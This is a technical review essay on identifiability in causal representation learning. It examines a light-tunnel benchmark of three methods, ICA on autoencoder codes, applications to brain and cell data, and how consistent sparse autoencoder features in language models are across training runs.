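Those reflections matter because the dimming depends only on the difference between the angles, so settings of 10° and 40° dim the light as much as settings of 50° and 80°. If the image contained nothing else about the polarisers, the mixing function would not be injective, and no method could recover both angles.

According to Gamella and colleagues, light reflected off the polariser frames forms a halo around the edge of the image, and this halo reveals each angle separately. As evidence, they report that networks trained with the true settings as labels can predict these settings from images. A small network had an average $R^2$ of 0.976 on the data for the first two methods below and 0.914 on the data for the third. The second method's image encoder, trained with labels, predicted the two angles with an $R^2$ of 0.993.

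The 0.993 is less decisive than it looks, because the team shifted one input at a time by a large amount in that dataset, and these shifts account for most of the variation. If an input isn't caused by any of the others, its own noise has a variance of at most 0.02, while a shift of at least 1 in one sixth of the images adds at least 0.139. A network that could only tell which input had shifted would therefore explain at least 87% of that input's variance.

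The lower score, 0.914, is better evidence. In the third dataset both angles vary over their whole range, and the process is symmetric around zero. Reversing the sign of both angles doesn't change the dimming, so the best guess for each angle from the dimming alone would be zero, with an $R^2$ of zero. Even with perfect predictions of the three light levels, the average over five inputs could then not exceed 0.6. If 0.914 is a plain average, the $R^2$ for the two angles must have averaged at least 0.79. So the images do contain information about the individual angles, although it is probably much fainter than the information about colour.

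### Contrastive learning from interventions

Causal representation learning is the task of recovering latent variables that may cause one another. Gamella and colleagues chose one method from each of three families and trained each method from five random starts.

The contrastive method comes from *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*. It assumes that each latent variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus Gaussian noise, and that the mixing function is deterministic. (The theory can be extended to additive noise, but the implementation assumes none.) It also requires, for every latent variable, an environment with an intervention on that variable alone. Under these conditions, the theorem guarantees that the latent variables can be recovered up to order and scale, along with the causal graph among them.

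The team drew the five inputs from a model of exactly this kind and collected 10,000 images without interventions and 10,000 for each of five interventions.

| | Real images | Simulated images |
|---|---|---|
| MCC | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Errors in the causal graph | 7.6 | 2.0 |

The graph score counts missing and extra arrows, and a reversed arrow counts twice. The team always kept as many arrows as the true graph has, which an analyst with real data could not do. Each misplaced arrow therefore counts as two errors, one for the missing arrow and one for the arrow that replaced it. Halving the scores gives one wrong arrow for the graphs from simulated images and almost four on average for those from real images. The five runs on real images also produced very different graphs.

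Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is highly sensitive to noise in the mixing process. They suggest that noise may leave it too little statistical power to detect interventions in the latent space, which it needs to do. But the interventions were large, between 7 and 20 times the standard deviation of an input's own noise, and a small network trained with labels could recover the settings from the same noisy images. So if noise is the cause, it must disturb the training in some way other than hiding the information.

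The comparison also can't isolate the effect of noise, because the simulated images differ from the real ones in their reflections too. To test noise separately, researchers could use the tunnel to photograph each setting many times and average the pictures, which would reduce the noise but keep the reflections. Or they could add realistic noise to the simulated images and see whether the score drops sharply.

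An MCC of 0.891 doesn't necessarily indicate good recovery either. The test images came from all six environments. If the team computed MCC over all of them together, a component that encoded only whether its input had been shifted would have a correlation of at least 0.93 with that input when the input has no causes. Scoring each environment separately would reveal this, as it would with a collapsed iVAE. This also makes the failure on real images look worse, because a code that only detected the interventions should have scored far above 0.285.

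### Several views of the same settings

Dingling Yao and others published the multiview method in 2024. It needs two or more sets of measurements, called views, each of which depends on some of the latent variables through its own smooth, invertible function. The latent variables may depend on each other in almost any way. The theorem guarantees that the method recovers the variables two views share, as a block, and discards the rest.

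Gamella and colleagues used the images as one view, since they depend on all five inputs. A second view combined the lamp's current with the light sensors in front of and between the polarisers, which respond only to the three light levels. The readings of the two angle sensors were the third and fourth views. The team also specified for the method which inputs each pair of views shared.

For the images and the light sensors, the method recovered the colours reasonably well, with typical $R^2$ values of about 0.81 for red, 0.70 for green and 0.88 for blue in the team's search over settings. It did so even though this is the one case that violates the theory's assumptions, since different lamp settings can produce similar readings in the second view. The method should have discarded the angles here, but their scores were about 0.3 and 0.6. These scores don't necessarily mean the method failed,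 because the inputs are causally related and the colours may predict the angles.

The method failed to recover either angle when images were paired with an angle sensor's readings. These pairs should have been easier, because the reading is almost a perfect linear copy of the angle, which makes the pairing close to training with labels. With the main experiment's batch size and learning rate and a temperature parameter of 0.1, the search gave an $R^2$ of about 0.38 for each angle. The team traced the problem to the image encoder, which missed the angles, and reports that the sensors' encoders worked as they should. This is hard to reconcile with the score, which averages over both encoders. If the sensor's encoder scored close to 1, the image encoder must have scored below zero, which is worse than a constant guess.

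The simulated images gave similar results, so noise does not obviously explain the failure. The encoder's design doesn't either, because the same encoder succeeded with labels. Gamella and colleagues guess that a self-supervised method struggles with the way the halo encodes the angles, whereas red, green and blue are in separate channels of the image. They stress that this is only a guess made after the fact.

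A more mundane explanation may be the measure of agreement between views, which the published settings list as cosine similarity. When two views share a single number and the code gives it a single component, the cosine similarity is 1 if the two components have the same sign and −1 if they don't. Training on that measure would reward only the right sign, which would worsen the results for the angles but not for the colours, which share three components. Whether this happened depends on details of the code, since the team ran a variant based on a different objective, Barlow Twins, which compares components across a batch of images.

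### Sequences with known interventions

The third method, CITRIS, dates from 2022 and learns from sequences. It assumes that each latent variable depends only on the previous time step and that the analyst knows which variable an intervention changed at each step. Its theory allows for noise in the observations. The method sorts the components of its code into groups, one for each latent variable.

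For this test the tunnel ran for 100,000 steps. Red light and the first polariser followed random walks, green drifted towards red, and blue towards green. The second polariser turned towards the first when blue was stronger than red, and away from it otherwise. At 70% of the steps the computer picked one input and set it to a random value.

Ideally, each group would predict its own input with an $R^2$ near 1 and any other input with an $R^2$ near 0. The average for the groups' own inputs was 0.092 on real images and 0.120 on simulated ones. The highest score for a wrong input was 0.620 on real images and 0.636 on simulated ones. The final test used 1,000 images with independently drawn inputs, so causal relations between the inputs can't explain the high scores for wrong inputs. CITRIS had learned something about the inputs, but much of that information was in the wrong group.

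Gamella and colleagues did not find out why. They tried a different prior, a smaller code, fixed groups and twice as much training, but none of these helped. They reasonably left out one part of the original procedure, a score for choosing among models, because it requires the true latent variables, which a user would not have. The scores they tracked during training did not suggest that this omission did much harm.

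### Misspecification or training

Gamella and colleagues tried to distinguish wrong assumptions from failed training. They drew the inputs exactly as each method requires, so the tunnel's optics were the only intended violation of the method's assumptions.

For the contrastive method, the difference between results on real and simulated images suggests misspecification, with the reservation about reflections. For the other two methods, the team could not rule out the choice of architecture, the limited sample or a combination of causes. The control is also weaker for these two methods than it seems, because equal scores on real and simulated images could hide two opposite effects. The simulator removes noise, which should make the angles easier to find, but blurs the halo, which should make them harder to find. Training the labelled network on simulated images and reporting its score for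 each angle would help settle this.

There is direct evidence that the implementations are fragile. The contrastive method failed whenever the noise in the causal model had a nonzero mean, even though subtracting a constant removes that difference. The team also found that a deeper image encoder helped, and reports that preprocessing and training choices could drastically change some results. They blame hyperparameters too, but their own search found the methods consistently bad rather than hard to tune. None of 54 combinations raised the contrastive method's average recovery score above 0.36, and the paper itself describes all three methods as not particularly sensitive to these settings.

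A coding error is possible but less likely than in most failed replications, because the team used the original code where they could, repeated synthetic experiments from the original papers, and got help from the developers of the first two methods.

### What the tunnel can't test

The experiment did not include the iVAE, and its theorems would guarantee little on these data. The inputs in the first dataset cause one another, so they are not independent given the environment. Even if they were independent, the interventions shift only the means, so the rotation problem would remain.

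A computer sampled the inputs, so the causal relations among them were synthetic. The experiment with the tunnel therefore tests assumptions about the mixing function, but it can't show whether causes in a cell or a climate follow a linear model.

Gamella and colleagues add that a method that fails in the tightly controlled box will probably fail on harder systems, but that success there would not guarantee success elsewhere. The inference from failure holds only if the other systems are harder in the same respects. CITRIS had done well on visually complex synthetic scenes, where the latent variables may leave stronger traces than a polariser's reflection does. A latent variable can be hard to find even when the physics is simple. As a next step for CITRIS, the team suggests a version of the test with only the three light levels, where the latent variables would be easier to find.

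### Is theory the bottleneck?

Researchers have mostly responded to the lack of real applications by proving identifiability under weaker assumptions. Gamella and colleagues argue that the theory is quite advanced and is "not the only bottleneck". They want comparable effort to go into robust, reproducible implementations, and they see a conflict of interest when the inventors of a method validate it only on data they generated themselves. A shortage of public, well-documented code limited their own choice of methods.

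Reizinger and colleagues attribute the problem to the theory's scope. Writing about self-supervised learning in general, they call for a "Singular Identifiability Theory" that would include finite data, the course of training, and the biases that come from architecture and initialisation. Their main example is SimCLR, a method that trains a network to give similar codes to altered copies of the same image. An existing proof shows that SimCLR recovers the latent variables if they lie evenly on a sphere and the alterations follow a particular symmetric distribution around each point. Heavy cropping, which matters a lot in practice, doesn't fit that distribution. The proof also can't explain why trained networks sometimes lose some of the latent variables altogether.

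The multiview result shows why the two positions are compatible. Better engineering might fix the image encoder, but no current theorem explains why it recovers the angles when given labels and misses them when a sensor supplies nearly the same information. The proposed theory is still a research programme, as its advocates acknowledge. I don't expect it to help anyone choose a method soon, whereas a working implementation would help immediately.

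### Replies and later work

Gamella and colleagues revised their paper after discussions with Francesco Locatello, a co-author of the multiview method, and his colleagues. They clarified why the mixing function is injective and corrected a statement about the $R^2$ score, but the measured failures still stand. In the original abstract, they described the tunnel as a system on which the methods "are expected to work" and reported that all of them failed to recover the inputs. In the revised abstract, they claim only that the tunnel satisfies the basic problem setup and that the methods fail to consistently recover the inputs.

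Locatello also co-authored the T-MEX paper, in which Yao and colleagues cite the tunnel study alongside their warning that people misread $R^2$ when latent variables cause one another. The warning applies to the high scores for inputs that the multiview method should have discarded, but it doesn't explain why the scores for the angles were too low.

Later work has used the tunnel for problems other than recovering the settings from the images. *CDFM* (2026) reports strong results for a model that infers the causal graph among measured variables, and *CIDER-FM* (2026) predicts how red light affects a light sensor when the polariser angles are hidden. As of December 2026, no published method appears to recover all five settings without labels.

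## Real data without a known answer

In the light tunnel, a computer recorded the true settings. Nobody has such a record for a brain or a cell, so researchers often check instead whether separate training runs agree, or whether the latent code predicts something they did measure.

Nelson and colleagues define the two kinds of identifiability so that a small error is allowed. Let $g$ and $g'$ be any two encoders that reach the lowest possible loss, and let $z(x)$ be the true latent variables behind an observation. The model is statistically identifiable with tolerance $\varepsilon$ if some allowed transformation $h$ gives

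$$\|g(x) - h(g'(x))\| \le \varepsilon$$

for almost every observation. It is structurally identifiable with tolerance $\delta$ if every such encoder satisfies

$$\|h(g(x)) - z(x)\| \le \delta$$

for some allowed $h$. If the allowed transformations are rigid (rotations, reflections and shifts), the second property implies the first with $\varepsilon = 2\delta$, because two codes that lie within $\delta$ of the same target lie within $2\delta$ of each other. Two runs that disagree by more than that therefore can't both be right.

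Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be independent with variance 1, and let the measurements be $x_1 = z_1 + 0.5z_2$ and $x_2 = 0.5z_1 + z_2$. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most, returns multiples of $z_1 + z_2$ and $z_1 - z_2$. With enough data, every run gives the same result apart from signs, so the MCC between runs is 1, but the MCC with the true latent variables is only 0.71.

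### How closely trained networks agree

Nelson and colleagues compared pairs of networks that other researchers had trained on the same data. They aligned each pair of codes by a permutation with sign flips, by a rigid map with a common scale, and by an arbitrary linear map. They also ran linear ICA on each code separately and matched the resulting components. The errors below are average distances between aligned codes, divided by the largest distance between any two codes.

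| Networks | Permutation | Rigid map | Linear map | ICA, then permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (language models) | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 |
| ResNet-18 (image classifiers) | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

A masked autoencoder learns to fill in hidden patches of an image. For the first pair, ICA closed 59% of the gap between the permutation and the rigid map without using information about which codes belonged together. For Pythia, it closed only 25%, so there is little reason to expect the individual components ICA finds in one Pythia model to appear in the other.

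Nelson and colleagues call the linear alignment of the language models excellent, but their table doesn't establish this. The error is measured relative to the distance between the two most distant codes, so if a few codes are extreme outliers, an error of 0.131 could be as large as a typical code's distance from the average. Comparing it with the error of a constant guess would show whether it is. They also fitted and scored each map on the same data, and a linear map between codes with 768 components has almost 590,000 coefficients, so overfitting could have lowered the error. Finally, their definition limits the error for almost every observation, but the table reports averages.

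Theory gives only loose predictions here. The linear identifiability theorem for language models assumes that two models make identical predictions, and *Challenges in Explaining Representational Similarity Through Identifiability* notes that practical models rarely meet this condition. For masked autoencoders, the theorem of Nelson and colleagues predicts a nearly rigid map if the decoders nearly preserve distances. But allowing any matrix instead of only a rigid map cut the first pair's error from 0.109 to 0.036, so most of the rigid map's error came from linear distortion.

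A more direct test of this theorem used autoencoders trained on handwritten digits, with a setting that controlled how closely the decoders preserved distances. When the decoders preserved distances more closely, the codes from pairs of autoencoders agreed more, as predicted, but the autoencoders reconstructed the digits less well. The most reproducible codes came from the extreme setting, where the networks were linear and therefore least flexible.

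### ICA after an ordinary autoencoder

Nelson and colleagues tested whether ICA recovers true latent variables, using four image benchmarks where those variables are known. They trained plain autoencoders on the images and applied ICA to the codes. Their main score, modularity, is 1 if each component depends on a single latent variable.

| Benchmark | Autoencoder | Autoencoder and ICA | β-TCVAE |
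|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D (simple rendered shapes) | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Falcor3D (rendered living room) | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Isaac3D (rendered kitchen) | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| MPI3D (photographs of a robot arm) | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.51 |

The gains on rendered images are large for such a simple method, but on the only real photographs, ICA added 0.02, with a standard error of 0.12. The comparison also leaves out autoencoders whose codes can take only a limited set of values. The best of these, QLAE, scored 0.95 on Shapes3D and 0.61 on MPI3D. The weight decay strength (the size of the penalty on large weights) and the stopping point for training were chosen partly using the true latent variables, which would be impossible on data without a known answer.

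### Cell microscopy

Biologists often switch off a gene, stain the cells and photograph them. Pictures from different plates also differ for technical reasons, and a classifier can pick up these batch effects instead of biological differences. Nelson and colleagues trained decision trees on codes from OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder for such pictures, to tell cells with a switched-off gene from untreated ones. They tested the trees on plates not used to train them.

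The table gives the AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random treated picture above a random untreated one. Whitening transforms the code so that its components are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

| Gene | Original code | Whitened | Whitened, then ICA | Whitened, then a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTOR | 0.663 | 0.690 | 0.705 | 0.679 |
| EIF3H | 0.682 | 0.724 | 0.749 | 0.725 |
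| PLK1 | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.815 | 0.792 |

ICA also gave the highest AUROC for the other three genes. For MTOR, whitening alone accounts for 0.027 of the 0.042 total gain. The random rotation is a good control because it keeps all the information in the whitened code and changes only the axes. Decision trees split on one component at a time, so ICA's advantage over the random rotation shows that its axes suit the task better.

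Nelson and colleagues had no ground truth, so they used the record of which gene the experimenters had switched off. This record doesn't show that any component represents a batch effect or a biological process, since a tree can do better even if the components are only somewhat less mixed. They also didn't test the assumption that biological and technical variables are independent, which fails if a laboratory puts certain treatments on certain plates. They fitted the whitening and ICA to pictures from all plates, including the ones later held out. This leaked no labels, but the gain might be smaller on a plate not used in the fitting.

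### Brain recordings

Khemakhem and colleagues applied the iVAE to functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The data came from six regions in and around one person's hippocampus, scanned at rest on 84 days, with the day as the auxiliary variable. Those 84 values are far more than the 13 the theorem requires for six latent variables with changing means and variances. The researchers used the recovered variables to infer which regions influence which, and compared the inferred influences with known anatomy.

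Anatomy can be used to rule out an arrow between regions that have no connection, but not to confirm that one region influenced another during the scans. In a densely connected part of the brain, many wrong graphs would be consistent with the anatomy. The analysis also assumed that only the distribution of the latent variables changed from day to day, while the mixing stayed fixed. A slightly different head position in the scanner would violate this assumption, and the estimated graph might still agree with the anatomy.

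Ding Zhou and Xue-Xin Wei introduced pi-VAE in 2020 for recordings of single neurons. It combines the iVAE's label-dependent prior with a Poisson distribution for the number of spikes. They tested it on recordings from a rat running along a track, using position and running direction as labels. The latent code followed the rat's position and separated the two directions.

Spike counts are discrete, so the corrigendum to the iVAE paper might seem to rule out any guarantee. For Poisson counts, however, there is another way to remove the noise. If a neuron's firing rate is $\lambda$ and its count is $x$, then for any $s$ between 0 and 1,

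$$\mathbb E\big[s^x\big] = \mathbb E\big[e^{-(1-s)\lambda}\big].$$

The right side is the Laplace transform of the distribution of rates, so it determines that distribution. The same argument works for many neurons at once if their counts are independent given the rates. The rest of the iVAE proof then applies to the rates, provided that they are an injective function of the latent variables. But the counts of real neurons often vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, and then the formula gives the wrong distribution of rates.

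Comparing pi-VAE's latent code with behaviour is a problematic test because the model receives the behaviour during training. A collapsed code that contained only the label, here the rat's position and direction, would track position perfectly. Differences in the code between moments with the same position and direction would be more informative, for example if they tracked running speed and the model had never received speed.

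CEBRA, which Steffen Schneider, Jin Hwa Lee and Mackenzie Mathis published in 2023, uses contrastive learning with either behaviour or time as the auxiliary variable. They judged it by how well the code predicts behaviour, and by how well a linear map turns the code from one run or animal into the code from another. Training on the same behavioural label, such as position, pushes all these codes towards that label, which may account for part of their agreement. Their control, training on shuffled labels, rules out agreement that arises without any link between label and neurons, but the codes may still agree mainly because each reproduces the label. The version trained on time alone avoids this problem, so its consistency is better evidence about the recordings. Even then, consistency up to a linear map doesn't justify reading a single component as a variable that the brain uses.

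### Single cells with known perturbations

Gene-switching experiments can also record how active thousands of genes are in each cell. In *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling*, Lopez, Tagasovska and colleagues (2022) built sVAE+, a VAE for such data. Its auxiliary variable is the perturbation each cell received. A perturbation can shift the mean of a latent variable, but the variance stays at 1.

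If only the latent means change, the iVAE theorem leaves a rotation undetermined. Lopez and colleagues add the assumption that each perturbation affects only a few latent variables. In the example where latent means differ between day, night and dusk, the 45-degree rotation raised the number of nonzero entries from two to four, so a prior that favours few effects would also favour the original axes. It would favour the same axes even if each perturbation really affected both latent variables, so finding few targets per perturbation doesn't confirm that the biology is sparse.

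The model treats gene counts as draws from a negative binomial distribution, which allows more variation than a Poisson. The calculation above extends to this case if the amount of extra variation is known, but sVAE+ has to learn it for every gene.

Lopez and colleagues could score the recovery of latent variables only on simulated cells. On two large real datasets, they tested how well a trained model transferred to new perturbations, and the models that assumed sparse effects did best. This test is demanding because the experimenters knew which perturbation each cell had received. But it measures the performance of the whole model, so better transfer doesn't show that a single component represents the activity of a single biological process. It also doesn't test the assumption that such processes vary independently among cells with the same treatment, which is doubtful because processes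 in a cell regulate one another.

### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

Language models raise the same problem, although researchers can read every internal number. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns a model's activations (the values inside one of its layers) into a longer code in which most components are zero. Each component, usually called a feature, has a direction, and the decoder rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of the nonzero features' directions. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept.

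Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. They matched the features of two SAEs one-to-one, once by the encoder's weights and once by the decoder's. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For one layer of Pythia-160M, 42% of the 32,768 features were shared, compared with 30% for a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B. Even among nine SAEs on the same Pythia layer, about 35% of each SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the others.

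Many of the unshared features were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well where it would be active. Yet the feature paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features that the model uses.

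A few months later, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, replied that much higher consistency is possible. They averaged the cosine similarity over all matched pairs of decoder directions and reached about 0.80 on Pythia-160M with TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active. Random directions would score about 0.15. The 0.80 isn't directly comparable with the 42%, because Song and colleagues used a different layer, half as many features and a more lenient measure. They also chose the settings that gave the highest consistency. Still, 83% of their pairs had a similarity above 0.58, so the agreement was substantial. It was weaker for rare features, averaging 0.51 in the rarest group and 0.96 in the most common.

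Song and colleagues support their case with a uniqueness theorem. If every activation is an exact combination of at most $k$ directions, and different sparse combinations never give the same activation, then suitable data determine the directions up to order and scale. For $d$ directions, the theorem asks for

$$k\binom{d}{k}^2$$

specially chosen examples. In their smallest simulation, with 16 directions and three active at a time, that is 940,800, and they used 50,000 random ones. For 16,384 directions it would be about $3.6\times10^{16}$ even if only two were ever active, and they trained on 500 million tokens. Fewer examples may well be enough, as the TopK SAE's score of 0.97 against the true directions in that simulation suggests, but the theorem doesn't explain the result for Pythia. (An older type of SAE scored 0.63 there, which is close to what random directions would reach in so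 small a space.)

Song and colleagues' simulations also show that runs can disagree even when the match with the truth is high. When the SAE had 160 features for 80 true directions, its match with the truth was 0.95, but the match between runs was only 0.77. The score against the truth counts only the best 80 features, so the other 80 can differ between runs without lowering it. Song and colleagues describe agreement between runs as a practical lower bound on the match with the truth. That held in their simulations, but the PCA example shows that it can't hold in general.

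### Which features come back

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of the language model GPT-2. A feature counted as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. More training reduced the share of unstable features, which levelled off at around 8%.

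Removing the unstable features harmed the reconstruction and the language model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features were also more likely to respond to punctuation or fragments of words.

The type of SAE made a large difference to feature stability. With an older design that penalises the sum of the activations, 81% of features were stable and only 0.3% unstable, but the reconstruction explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%. The penalty may help each run find the same true directions, or it may bias every run in the same way. Counting how often features reappear across runs can't distinguish these explanations.

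Gerasimov and colleagues propose that unstable features often result from a small-scale rotation problem. In a simulation, they placed 20 of 100 true directions in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 reliably, but a feature for the plane came back in only about a quarter of the runs. The plane was reproducible, which amounts to recovery of a block. The data may still determine the 20 directions, however. Each example combined eight directions, so about a third of the examples contained exactly one from the plane, which can be identified once the other seven are known. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered the directions by grouping examples with one active unstable feature. The main obstacle in this simulation seems to be the SAE's training rather than a lack of information.

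The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear because the unstable features spanned the equivalent of 450 to 500 of the 768 available dimensions. A block that large provides very little information, and two unrelated blocks of that size would overlap a good deal anyway.

The same team also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Most stable features disappeared, but automatic descriptions of the remaining features could still score highly. A convincing description is therefore poor evidence that a feature reflects something the language model learned.

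Training the language models themselves from different seeds adds another difficulty. According to the forum post *Features of SAEs are universal*, an SAE trained on one Pythia model could reconstruct another's activations only after a fitted rotation, with which it explained 85% to 99% of their variance. That supports a shared structure up to rotation, but a list of features from one model can't be applied to the other until the two models are aligned.

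### Learning from differences between texts

Ordinary SAEs are trained to reconstruct whole activations. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) instead trains on the differences between the activations for two texts. If concepts are encoded linearly, a difference equals $A\,\delta$, where $\delta$ lists how much each concept changed and each column of $A$ is one concept's direction. Concepts that don't change contribute nothing to the difference, so $A$ needs columns only for the ones that do. The sparse shift autoencoder learns a code that reconstructs these differences with few nonzero entries.

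The theorem guarantees recovery up to order and scale, even if no pair of texts differs in only one concept. Suppose there are three concepts and every pair differs in exactly two of them, with all three combinations occurring. The change in the first concept is zero in one of the three kinds of pair, but the sum of the changes in the first two concepts is almost never zero in any of them. Replacing the first concept with that sum therefore makes the code denser. The general proof shows that every mixture of concepts does the same.

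The proof requires changes that vary continuously, which rules out exact cancellation. The conclusion can fail for binary concepts. Suppose any change in tense or voice is $1$ or $-1$. In 20% of pairs only the tense changes, in 20% only the voice, and in 60% both do. The correct code has 1.6 nonzero entries on average. A code made of the sum and the difference has only 1.4, because one of the two is zero whenever both concepts change. The method would select this wrong code, which would also reconstruct every difference perfectly.

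The analyst also has to assume that the language model encodes concepts linearly. They have to know how many concepts vary and how many change in a typical pair, and unlabelled texts don't provide these numbers.

### Known concepts in generated sentences

A direct test needs texts whose concepts are known. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated more than 380,000 English sentences from a grammar and labelled each with its voice, tense, sentiment and domain, such as news or fantasy. They trained several kinds of SAE, including sparse shift autoencoders, on activations from two small language models.

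According to the DCI scores, most features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. A probe typically needed about ten features to reach its best performance at predicting a concept. So a reader who finds one feature for past tense has probably found only part of what the SAE encodes about tense.

Mueller and colleagues then strongly activated the feature that best matched each concept and measured the effects with probes on the last layer. They divided the change in the intended concept by the summed changes in all values of the other concepts. The average ratio ranged from 0.25 to 0.84. Since the sum covers seven to nine values, a typical side effect was roughly between a seventh and a half of the intended effect. Sparse shift autoencoders averaged between 0.29 and 0.50, so they didn't give clean control here despite their guarantee. However, two of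 the four concepts were binary, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

A direction can detect a concept well but control it poorly, and correlation with the concept tests only detection. Suppose the activations are $c_1(1,0) + c_2(1,1)$ for two concepts $c_1$ and $c_2$. Subtracting the second entry from the first gives $c_1$ exactly, so the direction $(1,-1)$ detects the first concept perfectly. But adding $(1,-1)$ to the activations raises $c_1$ by 2 and also lowers $c_2$ by 1.

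Activating two features together also changed the probes' outputs by almost exactly the sum of the separate changes, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98, so interactions between features don't explain the lack of selectivity. The strength of the intervention might partly explain it, because the main test set each feature to five times its highest value in the training data, far outside the range in which anyone had checked what the feature detects.

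### Does identifiability hold in practice?

Real data almost never meet the exact conditions of the theorems. In that sense, it is correct that "identifiability rarely holds in practice", but we can infer little from it about whether a code is useful. A GPT-2 feature that reappears in more than 90 of 95 further runs can't be due to the random seed alone, even though no theorem covers the training that produced it.

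The claim of approximate recovery has to be judged separately for statistical and structural identifiability. Researchers can measure the degree of statistical identifiability, and their results range from weak agreement between single components of Pythia to very good agreement for common SAE features. None of the applications to brains or cells directly tests structural identifiability. The microscopy and single-cell studies come closest because researchers deliberately changed the system, but they used the changes to score predictions, not to check what single components represent.

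Researchers could run such a check on existing data by withholding one measured variable from training, such as the rat's speed or the dose of a drug, and testing whether the same single component tracks it in every run, including among observations with the same label. If one does, that would support the interpretation of that component, though not of the others. Failure would be harder to interpret, since the withheld variable might not be one of the latent variables, but repeated failure across many measured variables would be good evidence that the code is entangled.
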